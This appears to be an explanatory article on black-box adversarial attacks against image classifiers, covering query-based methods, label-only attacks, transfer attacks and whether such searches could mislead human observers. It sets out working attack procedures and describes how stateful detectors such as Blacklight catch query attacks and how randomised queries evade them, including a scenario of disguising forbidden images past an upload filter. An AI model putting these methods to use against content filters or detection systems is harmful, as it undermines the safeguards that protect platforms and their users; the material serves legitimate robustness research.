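# Black-box adversarial attacks and crowdsourced tests of their transfer to human perception

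## What an adversarial example is and what an attacker can observe

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Image classifiers are usually neural networks, which are long calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets these parameters using labelled photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed photographs so slightly that the difference was hard to see, and AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered picture shown in the paper an ostrich.

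Much of the later research has concerned security, because face recognition and self-driving cars rely on networks of this sort. Attackers can rarely inspect such systems, but they can often submit an image and read the output. A black-box attack is one made without access to the target's parameters. An experimenter who shows a picture to a person is in a similar position, able to ask what the picture shows but unable to inspect the person's visual system. This similarity raises the question of whether the same methods can find images that mislead people, and whether crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, could supply the answers for such a search.

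### An elephant, a clock and a budget

A computer represents a photograph of an elephant as a list of numbers, x. If the photograph is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, the list has 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The attacker adds a second list of the same length, δ, called the perturbation. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) gives the usual formal condition that x + δ is an adversarial example if the model labels it differently from x.

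An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so an image of an elephant might be labelled a hippopotamus or a sofa. A targeted attack is harder because it succeeds only if the model gives one wrong label chosen in advance. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of an elephant labelled "clock".

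The definition so far would allow an attacker to paste a photograph of a clock over the elephant. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change they allow, and choose a norm to measure it. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose the attacker changes every value in the elephant picture by 2 levels out of 255. The L∞ norm of that perturbation is 2, or 2/255 if pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its L2 norm is about 776. The attacker could stay within the same L2 norm by changing nine values, or three pixels' worth, from 0 to 255 and leaving the rest of the picture alone, but an L∞ budget of 2 would rule that out. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the pixel scale.

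Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen label. Most later work fixes the budget first and looks for the most damaging image inside it. In the notation of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the attacker solves

maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier, y the correct label, p the choice of norm, and L the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from y. For a targeted attack one minimises the loss for the chosen wrong label instead.

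Typical L∞ budgets vary with the purpose. Tests of adversarially trained networks, which learn from adversarial examples in order to resist them, often use 4/255. At that budget, the best of the four such networks studied in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) fell from 79.7% correct on clean photographs to 62.3% under attack, and the weakest fell from 71.0% to 42.2%. Wang and colleagues treat 16/255 as common practice for attacks that transfer from one model to another. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) used 32/255, and 40/255 in one condition, to influence people. Perturbations of that size are easy to see on a screen.

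How visible a perturbation is depends on its pattern as well as on its budget, ε. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on models that take in both images and text, reports a test in which people sorted pictures into "perturbed" and "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered pictures at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. In a second test, which compared four attack methods at ε = 16, people picked out 84% of the images from one method and only about 30% from two others.

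The definition of an adversarial example does not require the perturbation to be invisible. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the usual shorthand (a picture that looks normal to us and fools the machine) would make adversarial examples for people impossible by definition. If the elephant picture makes a person answer "clock", that person's perception has changed, so the perturbation was not imperceptible. The shorthand also leaves open what would count as a mistake when a person makes it. Elsayed and colleagues take the label that people gave to the clean photograph as correct, and assume that a small perturbation does not change what the picture really shows. That assumption is reasonable when ε is 2 levels but less reasonable as ε grows, because a large enough perturbation can turn the picture into one of a clock.

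### Why tiny changes add up

A very simple classifier shows how a change of only 2 levels out of 255 could make a program mistake an elephant for something else. Suppose the program computes a score for "clock rather than elephant" by rescaling each of the image's 150,528 values to run from 0 to 1, multiplying each by a weight, and adding up the products. Suppose also that every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and that the attacker changes each rescaled value by 2/255.

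If the attacker gives each change the sign of its weight, every product pushes the score upwards, and it moves by

150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8.

If a coin toss picks the signs, most of the pushes cancel. The sum of n random signs typically has a size of about √n, so the score typically moves by

√150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03.

The aligned perturbation is about 388 times as effective as the other, though both have the same L∞ and L2 norms and look similar, like faint static.

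Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this argument in general form. For an image with n values and weights of average size m, the aligned change moves the score by εmn, whereas the expected effect of random noise is zero. The effect grows with n, while the L∞ norm of the change stays at ε. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. To a human eye, the perturbation had no evident connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

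Real networks show the same gap between aligned and random changes. Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small digit-reading network's accuracy to 0% with perturbations whose standard deviation was about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable to people, but the network still labeled 51% of them correctly.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that linear behaviour is the primary cause of the weakness in deep networks, but later evidence counts against this. A typical deep network behaves linearly only within small regions of its input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a photograph and its adversarial version lie in different regions, with more boundaries between regions along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The weighted sum is best treated as an intuition for how small, aligned changes to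 many inputs add up.

### What the attacker can observe

The whole trick rests on knowing 150,528 signs, and how an attacker can get them depends on what the target reveals.

An attacker with full access can calculate them. This is a white-box attack: it uses the model's parameters and its gradient, the list that tells for each pixel value how the loss would change if that value rose a little. Goodfellow and colleagues' recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes one line,

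δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss used in training, θ stands for the parameters and ∇ₓ J is the gradient.

An attacker without the model's parameters can still send it images and learn from its outputs, which is called a query attack. If the model returns a score for every category, a slight change to the elephant picture slightly shifts the score for "clock", and the attacker can estimate the gradient from many such changes. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) described two services that returned less. Google Cloud Vision gave scores for only a few top categories, and Google Photos gave labels without scores. When only the top label is visible, the attacker learns almost nothing until an alteration to the image is large enough to change that label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued in *Decision-Based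 Adversarial Attacks* that this case deserves the most attention, because deployed systems rarely give out scores.

An attacker who cannot query the target model can still build an adversarial example on another model, the surrogate, and hope it also works on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it succeeds often enough to be a standard method.

Ilyas and colleagues measured how many more queries an attack needs when the attacker has less information. They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale (about 13 levels out of 255). The table shows their median number of queries beside the levels of access; the scores for the elephant are invented.

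| What the attacker observes | For the elephant picture | Type of attack | Median queries, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | The effect of every pixel value on the loss | White-box | Not applicable |
| A score for every category | "elephant 0.93 … clock 0.0001" | Query | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | "elephant 0.93" | Query | 49,624 |
| The top label only | "elephant" | Query | 2.7 million |
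| No answers | Nothing | Transfer | Not applicable |

Hiding all scores except the top one meant the attack needed about four times as many queries. Hiding that last score as well, which left only the label, multiplied the number of queries by a further 54. Success fell from 99.2% to 90%, although the label-only figure is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000. The label alone is therefore enough in principle, and a fast computer can make the required number of queries.

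### A person as the target

A human observer, a person whose perception an experimenter tests, sits near the bottom of that table. As Elsayed and colleagues note, gradient methods need a kind of access that no one has to a brain. The experimenter sees only the observer's choices, often from just a few options. In a forced choice, the observer must pick one of the offered answers, for example "elephant" or "clock", even when neither seems right. With two options, someone who recognises nothing will still pick the expected answer half the time. For this reason, the test program in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to its ten category buttons to separate recognition from lucky guessing.

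Experimenters can get something like a score from people by asking how sure they are. Reznik and colleagues had 60 online participants choose between two categories and mark each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. This three-level scale is much coarser than the decimal scores a network outputs, but the ratings were informative. The majority verdict of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time overall, and about 93% of the time when the person felt certain.

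A larger difference is that an ordinary trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, while a person's answers can vary. In *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012) estimated from earlier perception experiments that an observer shown the same stimulus twice gives the same answer 70 to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing between two answers. Across those experiments, the variation arising inside the observer was on average 1.35 times as large as the variation in the stimuli, and about 0.8 times as large for simple perceptual tasks. Their own data came from a task in which people distinguished words from non-words, so the figures are only a guide to how people respond to images.

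Some of this noise varies with the brain's state from moment to moment. Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha (2026, *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*) recorded brain activity while six observers looked for faint striped patterns in over 6,000 trials each. Answers to two identical images agreed one or two percentage points more often when both images appeared at a favourable point in a brain rhythm of roughly ten cycles a second. An experimenter working through a web browser cannot time images to this rhythm.

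Brendel and colleagues observe that adding random elements to a network can badly hamper the estimation of gradients from its scores. Human answers already vary at random, which hampers a search in the same way. Averaging repeated answers would reduce this noise, but repetition changes the observer. In the data that Diependaele and colleagues used, participants completed the same block of trials twice, weeks apart for most participants, and were 5% more accurate on words the second time. An observer who has seen fifty versions of one elephant picture also knows what it shows. People also tire, so *Visual Noise Effect on Contour Integration and Gaze Allocation* spread its trials over two or three days. Reznik and colleagues' participants gave about 200 answers in a session of about twenty minutes, far fewer than the thousands or millions of queries in the table.

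A crowd can share the work of answering, but the target is then no longer one system. Any two of Reznik and colleagues' participants agreed 81.3% of the time on the same images. These images were difficult, designed to make networks disagree, so agreement on ordinary photographs should be higher. Pooled answers can reveal a tendency that many people share, but averaging would tend to hide a weakness peculiar to one observer. Reznik and colleagues say that directly targeting a single observer is experimentally difficult.

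### Two uses for people's answers

To test whether images made with a network also mislead people, the researcher finishes the altered elephant on a computer before anyone sees it, and uses participants' answers only as a measurement. This is a transfer attack with a human target. Veerabadran and colleagues ran such tests with several hundred participants and found a small, consistent bias towards the category that the perturbation was designed to make the network choose.

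The other question is whether people's answers can guide the search for such images. The researcher would show the crowd several versions of the elephant, use their choices to decide which changes to keep, and then show the next set. This would be a query attack on people, and everything that makes observers poor targets would make it harder.

A study can combine a black-box attack with human judgments without using those judgments to guide the attack. Reznik and colleagues used a black-box evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, and collected 10,080 judgments from online participants. The search queried networks, and participants judged only the 1,008 finished images.

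If network-made images sway people, then people and networks share some sensitivity, but that doesn't show whether a few thousand noisy human choices could steer a search. People might also have weaknesses that no network shares, even if network-made images failed to sway them. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes errors on ordinary noisy or varied inputs. They add that the argument doesn't require people and machines to have the same ones.

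## Attacks that work by querying the model

An attacker who can only send images to a model has to work out from its outputs which way to change each of the elephant picture's 150,528 values, which a white-box attacker can calculate directly. This is fairly straightforward if the model returns scores. If it returns only the top label, the attacker must first find images where a small change would flip that label.

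### One pixel value at a time

The most literal way to measure a gradient is the method of finite differences. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small step h and records the score for "clock", then lowers the same value by h and records the score again. The slope for that value is roughly

∂F/∂xⱼ ≈ [F(x + h·eⱼ) − F(x − h·eⱼ)] / 2h,

where F is the "clock" score and eⱼ is a list with a 1 in position j and zeros everywhere else. Each value costs two queries, so one gradient of a 224 × 224 colour picture costs 301,056. The attacker then takes a small step, and needs a new gradient for the next one.

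Early attacks used shortcuts to reduce the number of queries. ZOO, published in 2017, adjusted the picture a few coordinates at a time instead of first estimating the complete gradient. According to Ilyas and colleagues, methods of this type still needed on the order of millions of queries for a targeted attack on an ImageNet network. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues tried to make the number of queries independent of the size of the picture. One of their methods measured slopes along the main patterns of variation in the data instead of along single pixels.

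### Random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the pixel values at once. The attacker draws a random list u as long as the picture, adds a faint copy of it to the elephant, and records the "clock" score. The attacker then subtracts the same faint copy and records the score again. If adding u gave the higher score, the estimate moves towards u, and if subtracting gave the higher score, it moves away. With k such pairs the estimated gradient is

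g = (1/k) Σᵢ uᵢ · [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ,

where σ sets how faint the added pattern is. Each term is a finite difference taken along a random direction. The attacker changes every pixel value by a small fixed amount according to the sign of g, trims any value that has left the perturbation budget, and starts again.

In their 2018 experiments, Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries, or 25 pairs, for each gradient estimate. This is very few for Inception-v3, whose input has 268,203 values, so the estimate typically has a cosine of only about 0.01 with the true gradient, where 1 would mean perfect alignment and 0 a right angle. The attack still works because the cosine is nearly always positive. If σ is small and the scores are exact, each pair adds the square of the slope along its direction to the dot product of the estimate and the true gradient, and a square cannot be negative. A few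 hundred weakly aligned steps are therefore enough for the attack to succeed.

The scores have to be at least nearly exact. The σ in those experiments was 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about a quarter of one brightness level on the 0-to-255 scale. An ordinary screen would round away most of that pattern, so no person could answer such a query.

*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) reported the first query counts for the method. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures with randomly chosen target labels and an L∞ budget of 0.05, the method succeeded 99.2% of the time with a mean of 24,780 queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten categories, it succeeded 99.6% of the time with a mean of 4,910 queries. The ImageNet inputs have 87 times as many values as the CIFAR-10 inputs but took only five times as many queries. This suggests that the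 number of queries grows much more slowly than the number of pixels, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

Adversarial examples that must meet stricter requirements take far more queries to make. The same researchers made ten images that kept their wrong label when rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. These took a mean of 3.78 million queries each, even with the perturbation limit doubled to 0.1.

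They also dealt with services that report scores for only the top few categories. Such a service gives no "clock" score for a photograph of an elephant, so the attacker starts from a photograph of a clock. The attacker moves it closer to the elephant picture by shrinking the permitted distance from that picture, stops before "clock" drops off the list, uses NES to raise the "clock" score, and shrinks the distance again. With the top ten of 1,000 scores visible, this succeeded 95.5% of the time, with a mean of 104,342 queries.

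Google Cloud Vision was a harder target because its confidence scores appeared to be neither probabilities nor raw network outputs, and Google published no full list of the categories. Starting from a picture of a dog, Ilyas and colleagues produced an altered photograph of skiers that the service labelled "dog". For a photograph of a rifle, they lowered the highest score among all gun-like labels until the original label disappeared. Both attacks used a budget of 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255. These were demonstrations on single pictures, so they show that the attack can work on a commercial system but not how often it succeeds.

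### Random search and the Square Attack

*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) showed that the best existing methods were already optimal in a natural sense. Reducing the number of queries further required assumptions about what a useful perturbation looks like, for example that neighbouring pixels should change together. The attack that used this idea most effectively does not use the gradient at all.

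Random search is about as simple as optimisation gets: propose a random change, keep it if the result improves, and discard it otherwise. The skill lies in choosing which changes to propose. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, proceed as follows for the L∞ norm:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, setting each colour channel of each stripe to +ε or −ε at random.
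2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, toss a coin and set the whole square to +ε or −ε.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the lead of "elephant" over its closest rival has shrunk, and otherwise restore the old one.
4. Repeat with squares that get smaller on a fixed schedule, and stop when the label changes.

The first squares cover 5% of the picture, so they are about 50 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image. Every proposal uses nearly the whole budget at every pixel, so the attack doesn't move in tiny steps as NES does. It also requires knowing only which of two versions is better, not by how much.

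Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. It needed an average of 197 queries on Inception-v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16-BN, three standard image networks, and failed on at most 0.3% of pictures. On VGG-16-BN the median was one query, because the stripes it starts with were enough for at least half of the pictures on which it succeeded. The bandits attack from *Prior Convictions* averaged 957, 727 and 394 queries on the same networks. These attacks were untargeted, so the counts can't be compared directly with the 24,780 queries that NES needed to reach one chosen label.

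When the researchers replaced the Square Attack's solid squares with the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. They explain that the network's first layer passes small square filters over the image, and a solid square of changed pixels completely fills more of those filters than any other shape of equal area. The attack's efficiency therefore comes partly from knowledge of how its target is built, even though it has no access to the model's internals. There is no reason to expect stripes and squares to work equally well on a different kind of visual system.

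Attacks that don't use gradients can also expose weaknesses that white-box attacks miss. Some networks look robust because their gradients are nearly useless to an attacker, a condition known as gradient masking. On one adversarially trained digit classifier, at an L2 budget of 2.0, a gradient attack with 100 restarts left accuracy at 59.8%, while a single run of the Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%.

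### When only the label comes back

An attacker can estimate a score even when the model returns only a label. Ilyas and colleagues sent 50 copies of the current image, each with slightly different random noise, and counted how many the model still called "clock". An image well inside the "clock" region keeps its label under noise more often than one near the edge, so the proportion can replace the missing score, and NES proceeds as before. Each score then takes 50 queries rather than one, which explains most of the 54-fold increase in their query counts when the model returned only a label instead of its top score.

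Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's Boundary Attack uses neither the model's scores nor a substitute for them. It reverses the usual order by starting with an image that already has the wrong label and making it look steadily more like the original. An untargeted attack starts from random noise. To get the elephant labelled as a clock, the attack would start from an ordinary photograph of a clock. The decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where the model's answer changes, lies somewhere between the two photographs.

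The attack by Brendel and colleagues moves along this surface. Each round begins with a random sideways step that keeps the image at the same distance from the elephant. If the model still labels the image "clock", the attacker tries a small step towards the elephant and keeps the result only if the label stays the same. The attack also adjusts its step size as it goes. A smooth boundary looks flat close up, so about half of all small sideways steps should stay on the "clock" side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local curve and the attacker shortens them.

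In one example of a targeted attack, a photograph of a Dalmatian gradually became one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would see only a cat, but the model still classified the picture as a Dalmatian. Running the attack until it stopped improving took an average of 1.2 million queries per picture, measured over 20 pictures on ResNet-50. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradients. The query-based attack's final perturbations were about as small as those from white-box methods.

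The researchers also tried two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the name each model returned. These models were harder to fool than ImageNet networks. A few perturbations were as small as before, but most were thousands of times larger in mean squared error, and some left slightly visible noise.

The Boundary Attack gains little information from each step because it picks directions at random. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) estimates the boundary's orientation and uses it to choose the next step.

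The attacker first finds the boundary by bisection. The attacker blends the clock and elephant photographs in equal parts and queries the model for the label. If the label is "clock", the boundary lies nearer the elephant; otherwise, it lies nearer the clock. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the photographs.

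At that point x_b the attacker adds small random patterns uᵢ, asks for a label each time, and computes

v = (1/B) Σᵢ φ(x_b + r·uᵢ) · uᵢ,

where B is the number of patterns, r is their size, and φ is +1 if the answer is "clock" and −1 if it is anything else. This is almost the NES formula with yes-or-no answers in place of scores. It works only beside the boundary. Anywhere else every φ would be the same, and v would be an average of random patterns with no information in it.

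Finally, the attacker steps along v, deeper into the "clock" region, and bisects again between the new image and the elephant. This usually finds a boundary point closer to the elephant than the previous one, and the next round starts there. Chen and colleagues give targeted and untargeted versions for the L2 and L∞ norms.

| Method | Answer used | Task | Queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | All scores | One gradient of a 224 × 224 colour picture | 301,056 | Arithmetic |
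| NES | All scores | Targeted, L∞ 0.05 | Mean 24,780 | Ilyas and colleagues, 2017 |
| NES | Top ten scores | Targeted, L∞ 0.05 | Mean 104,342 | Ilyas and colleagues, 2017 |
| Square Attack | All scores | Untargeted, L∞ 0.05 | Mean 31 to 197 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| NES with a manufactured score | Top label | Targeted, L∞ 0.05 | Median 2.7 million | Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 |
| Boundary Attack | Top label | Untargeted, smallest L2 change | Mean 1.2 million | Brendel and colleagues |
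| HopSkipJump | Top label | Either, smallest L2 or L∞ change | Depends on when the attacker stops | Chen and colleagues |

These results all date from 2017 to 2019. Many attackers would need fewer queries than the two label-only counts in the millions. Brendel and colleagues point out that a barely visible perturbation takes far fewer queries than the smallest possible one.

### What the methods take for granted

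Attacks that need this many queries are practical only if queries are cheap. In 2018, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, according to Ilyas and colleagues. At that rate, a typical NES attack with full scores would cost about $60, and 2.7 million label-only queries would cost about $6,500. Slow responses and request limits can be as much of an obstacle as price.

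Some queries may also harm the attacker more than others. Suppose a website suspends accounts that upload forbidden images. An attacker trying to disguise such an image loses little when the filter passes a query, but can lose an account when the filter catches one. HopSkipJump would send many queries of both kinds during its bisection and direction estimate. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts label-only attacks to this situation by changing how they search for the boundary and estimate its direction, and reports significant improvements over standard attacks. Like the Boundary Attack, it assumes that the boundary is nearly flat at close range, which may not be true of every model.

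The methods also assume that the same image always gets the same answer. In a bisection search, if each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten in a row are right is only 35%, and one early mistake sends the search into the wrong half for good. Brendel and colleagues expected label-only attacks to cope better than score-based ones with models that contain random elements, but Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause later observed in *PopSkipJump* that existing attacks usually assume deterministic answers and often fail without them. They redesigned HopSkipJump for models whose answers vary. Human answers vary too, and compensating for this takes extra answers, which cost money.

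A long search also needs a target that stays the same. Each round of HopSkipJump starts from a boundary point found in the previous round, and the Square Attack keeps each square because it helped against the model at that moment. If the provider replaces the model during the search, the attacker's current image may no longer be on the decision boundary. A human observer who learns or tires during the experiment creates the same problem more gradually.

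### Newer attacks and defences that watch for queries

Much of the recent work concerns the label-only case. One common approach, ray search, looks for the direction in which the smallest change to the image changes the label. The attacker draws a straight line from the elephant in some direction and uses bisection to find how far along it the label changes. The attacker then turns the line little by little to shorten that distance, which guides the search much as a score would. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up this process and adds a version that also uses a surrogate for guidance. In the paper's own tests, the approach beat 13 earlier methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a model based on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text.

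The early stage of a targeted attack still takes many queries, because a photograph of a clock differs greatly from one of an elephant. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) argues that careful boundary estimates are wasted at this stage. Its attack uses the edges in the pictures to decide which parts to change first, then switches to boundary-following methods for fine adjustment once the image is close. *GuidedRay* (2026) also addresses targeted attacks that use only the model's labels, and focuses on finding good search directions.

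A query attack sends a long series of nearly identical pictures, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes several defences that look for this pattern. One keeps a compressed record of each account's queries and compares new images with old ones. Blacklight, a second defence, slides a window across each image and converts what it covers at each position into a short code, or hash. Pictures that differ only slightly share many codes, so too many matches raise an alarm. A third defence looks for a run of images on which the model's top two categories are almost tied, since an attacker following the boundary will produce such a run.

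Blacklight works very well against attackers who don't try to hide. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) ran several leading label-only attacks against it and counted any detected attack as a failure. Blacklight caught one of them in 95% of cases and the other competitors in 100%. A version of the paper's own attack avoided detection by randomising its queries so that they no longer shared codes. The high detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well Blacklight would detect an attacker who knows it is in use.

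A more sensitive alarm can flag more innocent users, because they also send similar pictures. Any system that relies on similarity could flag consecutive stills from a security camera as an attack. Other defences target the model's scores rather than the pattern of queries. Attackers adapt to these as well, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) is designed specifically to counter score-based attacks that adjust to the defence in place.

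Query attacks are even harder on models that take both images and text. According to *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), these attacks typically alternate between changing the image and changing the text, which requires a great many queries. The paper describes transfer attacks, which need no queries, as more practical for real systems.

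## Attacks that transfer from one model to another

A label-only query attack can take millions of queries for a single picture. A transfer attack instead computes the adversarial picture on a surrogate model whose parameters are available, then submits it to the target.

To get the elephant labelled "clock", the attacker might download a public image network and repeat one small white-box step:

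xₜ₊₁ = clip[ xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), clock)) ], starting from x₀ = x.

Here f is the surrogate, L is its loss for the label "clock", and α is the step size. The clip function keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and within the range 0 to 255. An untargeted attack uses the loss for "elephant" and adds the step instead of subtracting it. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, use a budget of 16 levels and 300 steps of 1 level each. Sixteen steps in one direction take a pixel value to the edge of the budget, so the remaining steps mostly adjust the perturbation as the gradient changes.

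The fast gradient sign method makes the full allowed change to an image in one step, which works poorly for targeted attacks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that most one-step targeted examples failed even on the network that supplied the gradient. They attribute this to the small number of labels that lie in any one direction. They counted at most 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels in a flat slice through the space of images, taken along the gradient and one random direction. An attack that takes many small steps can change direction towards the target label.

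Repeated steps can also fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. In the same slice, VGG-16 had a small hole in the region it labelled correctly, and the other four networks did not. An adversarial example inside that hole fools only VGG-16. Most techniques for improving transfer try to keep the perturbation from relying on quirks like this.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

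An attacker without a suitable surrogate can train one. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did so against a digit-reading network hosted by MetaMind, an online service that trained networks on customers' data. They had uploaded the training digits themselves, but MetaMind chose the network's design and returned only labels. The attack ran as follows:

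1. Collect a few starting images. In one version these were 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad.
2. Choose a type of network suited to the task.
3. Ask the target to label every image in the collection.
4. Train the surrogate on those labels.
5. Make a new image from each existing one, add it to the collection, and go back to step 3.

The formula for a new image is

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_c(x)),

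where c is the label that the target gave to x, F_c is the surrogate's score for that label, and λ was 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. This moves the image in the direction where the surrogate's score changes fastest, and a fresh label there helps to locate the target's decision boundary. When the researchers used random noise to choose the new images, the surrogates failed to learn. The collection doubles each round, so the 100 drawings became 6,400 images after six rounds.

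The surrogate built from the drawings classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, against about 95% for MetaMind's network. Even so, MetaMind's network misclassified 78.7% of the adversarial examples made on the surrogate. Starting from 150 standard test digits instead raised this to 84.2%. These were untargeted attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.3, almost five times the 16/255 common today, though the researchers judged the digits still readable. The researchers also fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google, on 96.2% and 88.9% of examples respectively, using surrogates that did little more than add up weighted inputs.

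A surrogate can therefore be fairly inaccurate and still be useful. On traffic signs, a surrogate with 60% accuracy produced examples that transferred about as well as, or better than, those from surrogates with 71%. The surrogate's design seems to matter more. When Papernot and colleagues tested nine designs on digits, the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76%, though they call the design's influence limited. The best design was a copy of the target's, and removing the layers that pass small filters over the image caused the largest drop. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to other kinds of classifier, and found that neural networks and logistic regression could serve as surrogates for every kind it tested except decision trees.

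The attacker needs to collect the 6,400 labels only once and can then use the finished surrogate on any number of pictures. In principle, people could supply the labels instead of a commercial service, though more slowly and less consistently.

### Averaging over models

Liu and colleagues made the first large-scale measurements of transfer between ImageNet networks. They took 100 photographs that five networks all classified correctly, and generated adversarial examples from them on one network at a time. The other networks labelled only 5 to 39% of the untargeted examples correctly. The surrogate gave every targeted example the chosen label, but the other networks did so for only 0 to 4% of them.

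Their solution was to attack several networks at once, an ensemble. The attacker averages the networks' outputs and minimises

−log[ Σᵢ αᵢ Jᵢ(x′) ],

where Jᵢ(x′) is the probability that network i assigns to "clock" and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Suppose there are four networks with equal weights. If a perturbation makes one network certain of "clock" and leaves the other three at zero, the average is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If it convinces three of them, the loss falls to 0.29. Exploiting the quirks of a single network therefore achieves little, and the attack has to find changes that affect several networks. These are more likely to affect a network outside the ensemble too.

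With four networks in the ensemble, the held-out fifth gave the chosen label for 11% of pictures when it was GoogLeNet and 46% when it was ResNet-50, with the other three in between. Some of this difference is probably because three of the five networks were ResNets, so a held-out ResNet always had two similar networks in the ensemble, while GoogLeNet had none.

Liu and colleagues also sent examples to the commercial service Clarifai without knowing its training data or list of labels. They judged that the service returned something close to the chosen label for 18% of the examples made on an ensemble and 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone.

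These perturbations were large by current standards, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 levels for the single-network attacks and 30 for the targeted ensemble attacks. By comparison, a perturbation within an L∞ budget of 16 has a root-mean-square size of at most 16.

Attacks that use much larger ensembles can work with much smaller changes to the picture. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged finished perturbations instead of network outputs. They computed untargeted perturbations on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the picture for each, and took the mean of all 2,700. They reasoned that the part peculiar to each network behaves like noise and cancels, while the shared part remains. With a budget of about 5 levels, these averaged perturbations reduced the accuracy of four test networks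 from 81.8% on clean photographs to 13.2%. Perturbations from ResNet-50 alone reduced it only to 63.3%, even though ResNet-50 was one of the four. However, all these networks came from one public library, so the 270 may have included some that were very similar to the test networks.

### Averaging over views

An attacker can also average over altered copies of the picture. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their version of this expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range T of random changes, such as rotations, scalings and shifts, and looks for the image x′ that maximises

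E_{t∼T}[ log P(clock | t(x′)) ] − λ · E_{t∼T}[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

The first term is the average log probability of "clock" over all the ways the picture might be turned, resized or moved. The second penalises visible differences from the original, where d measures colour distance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker can't compute these averages exactly, so at each step they draw some transformations at random and average the gradients through them.

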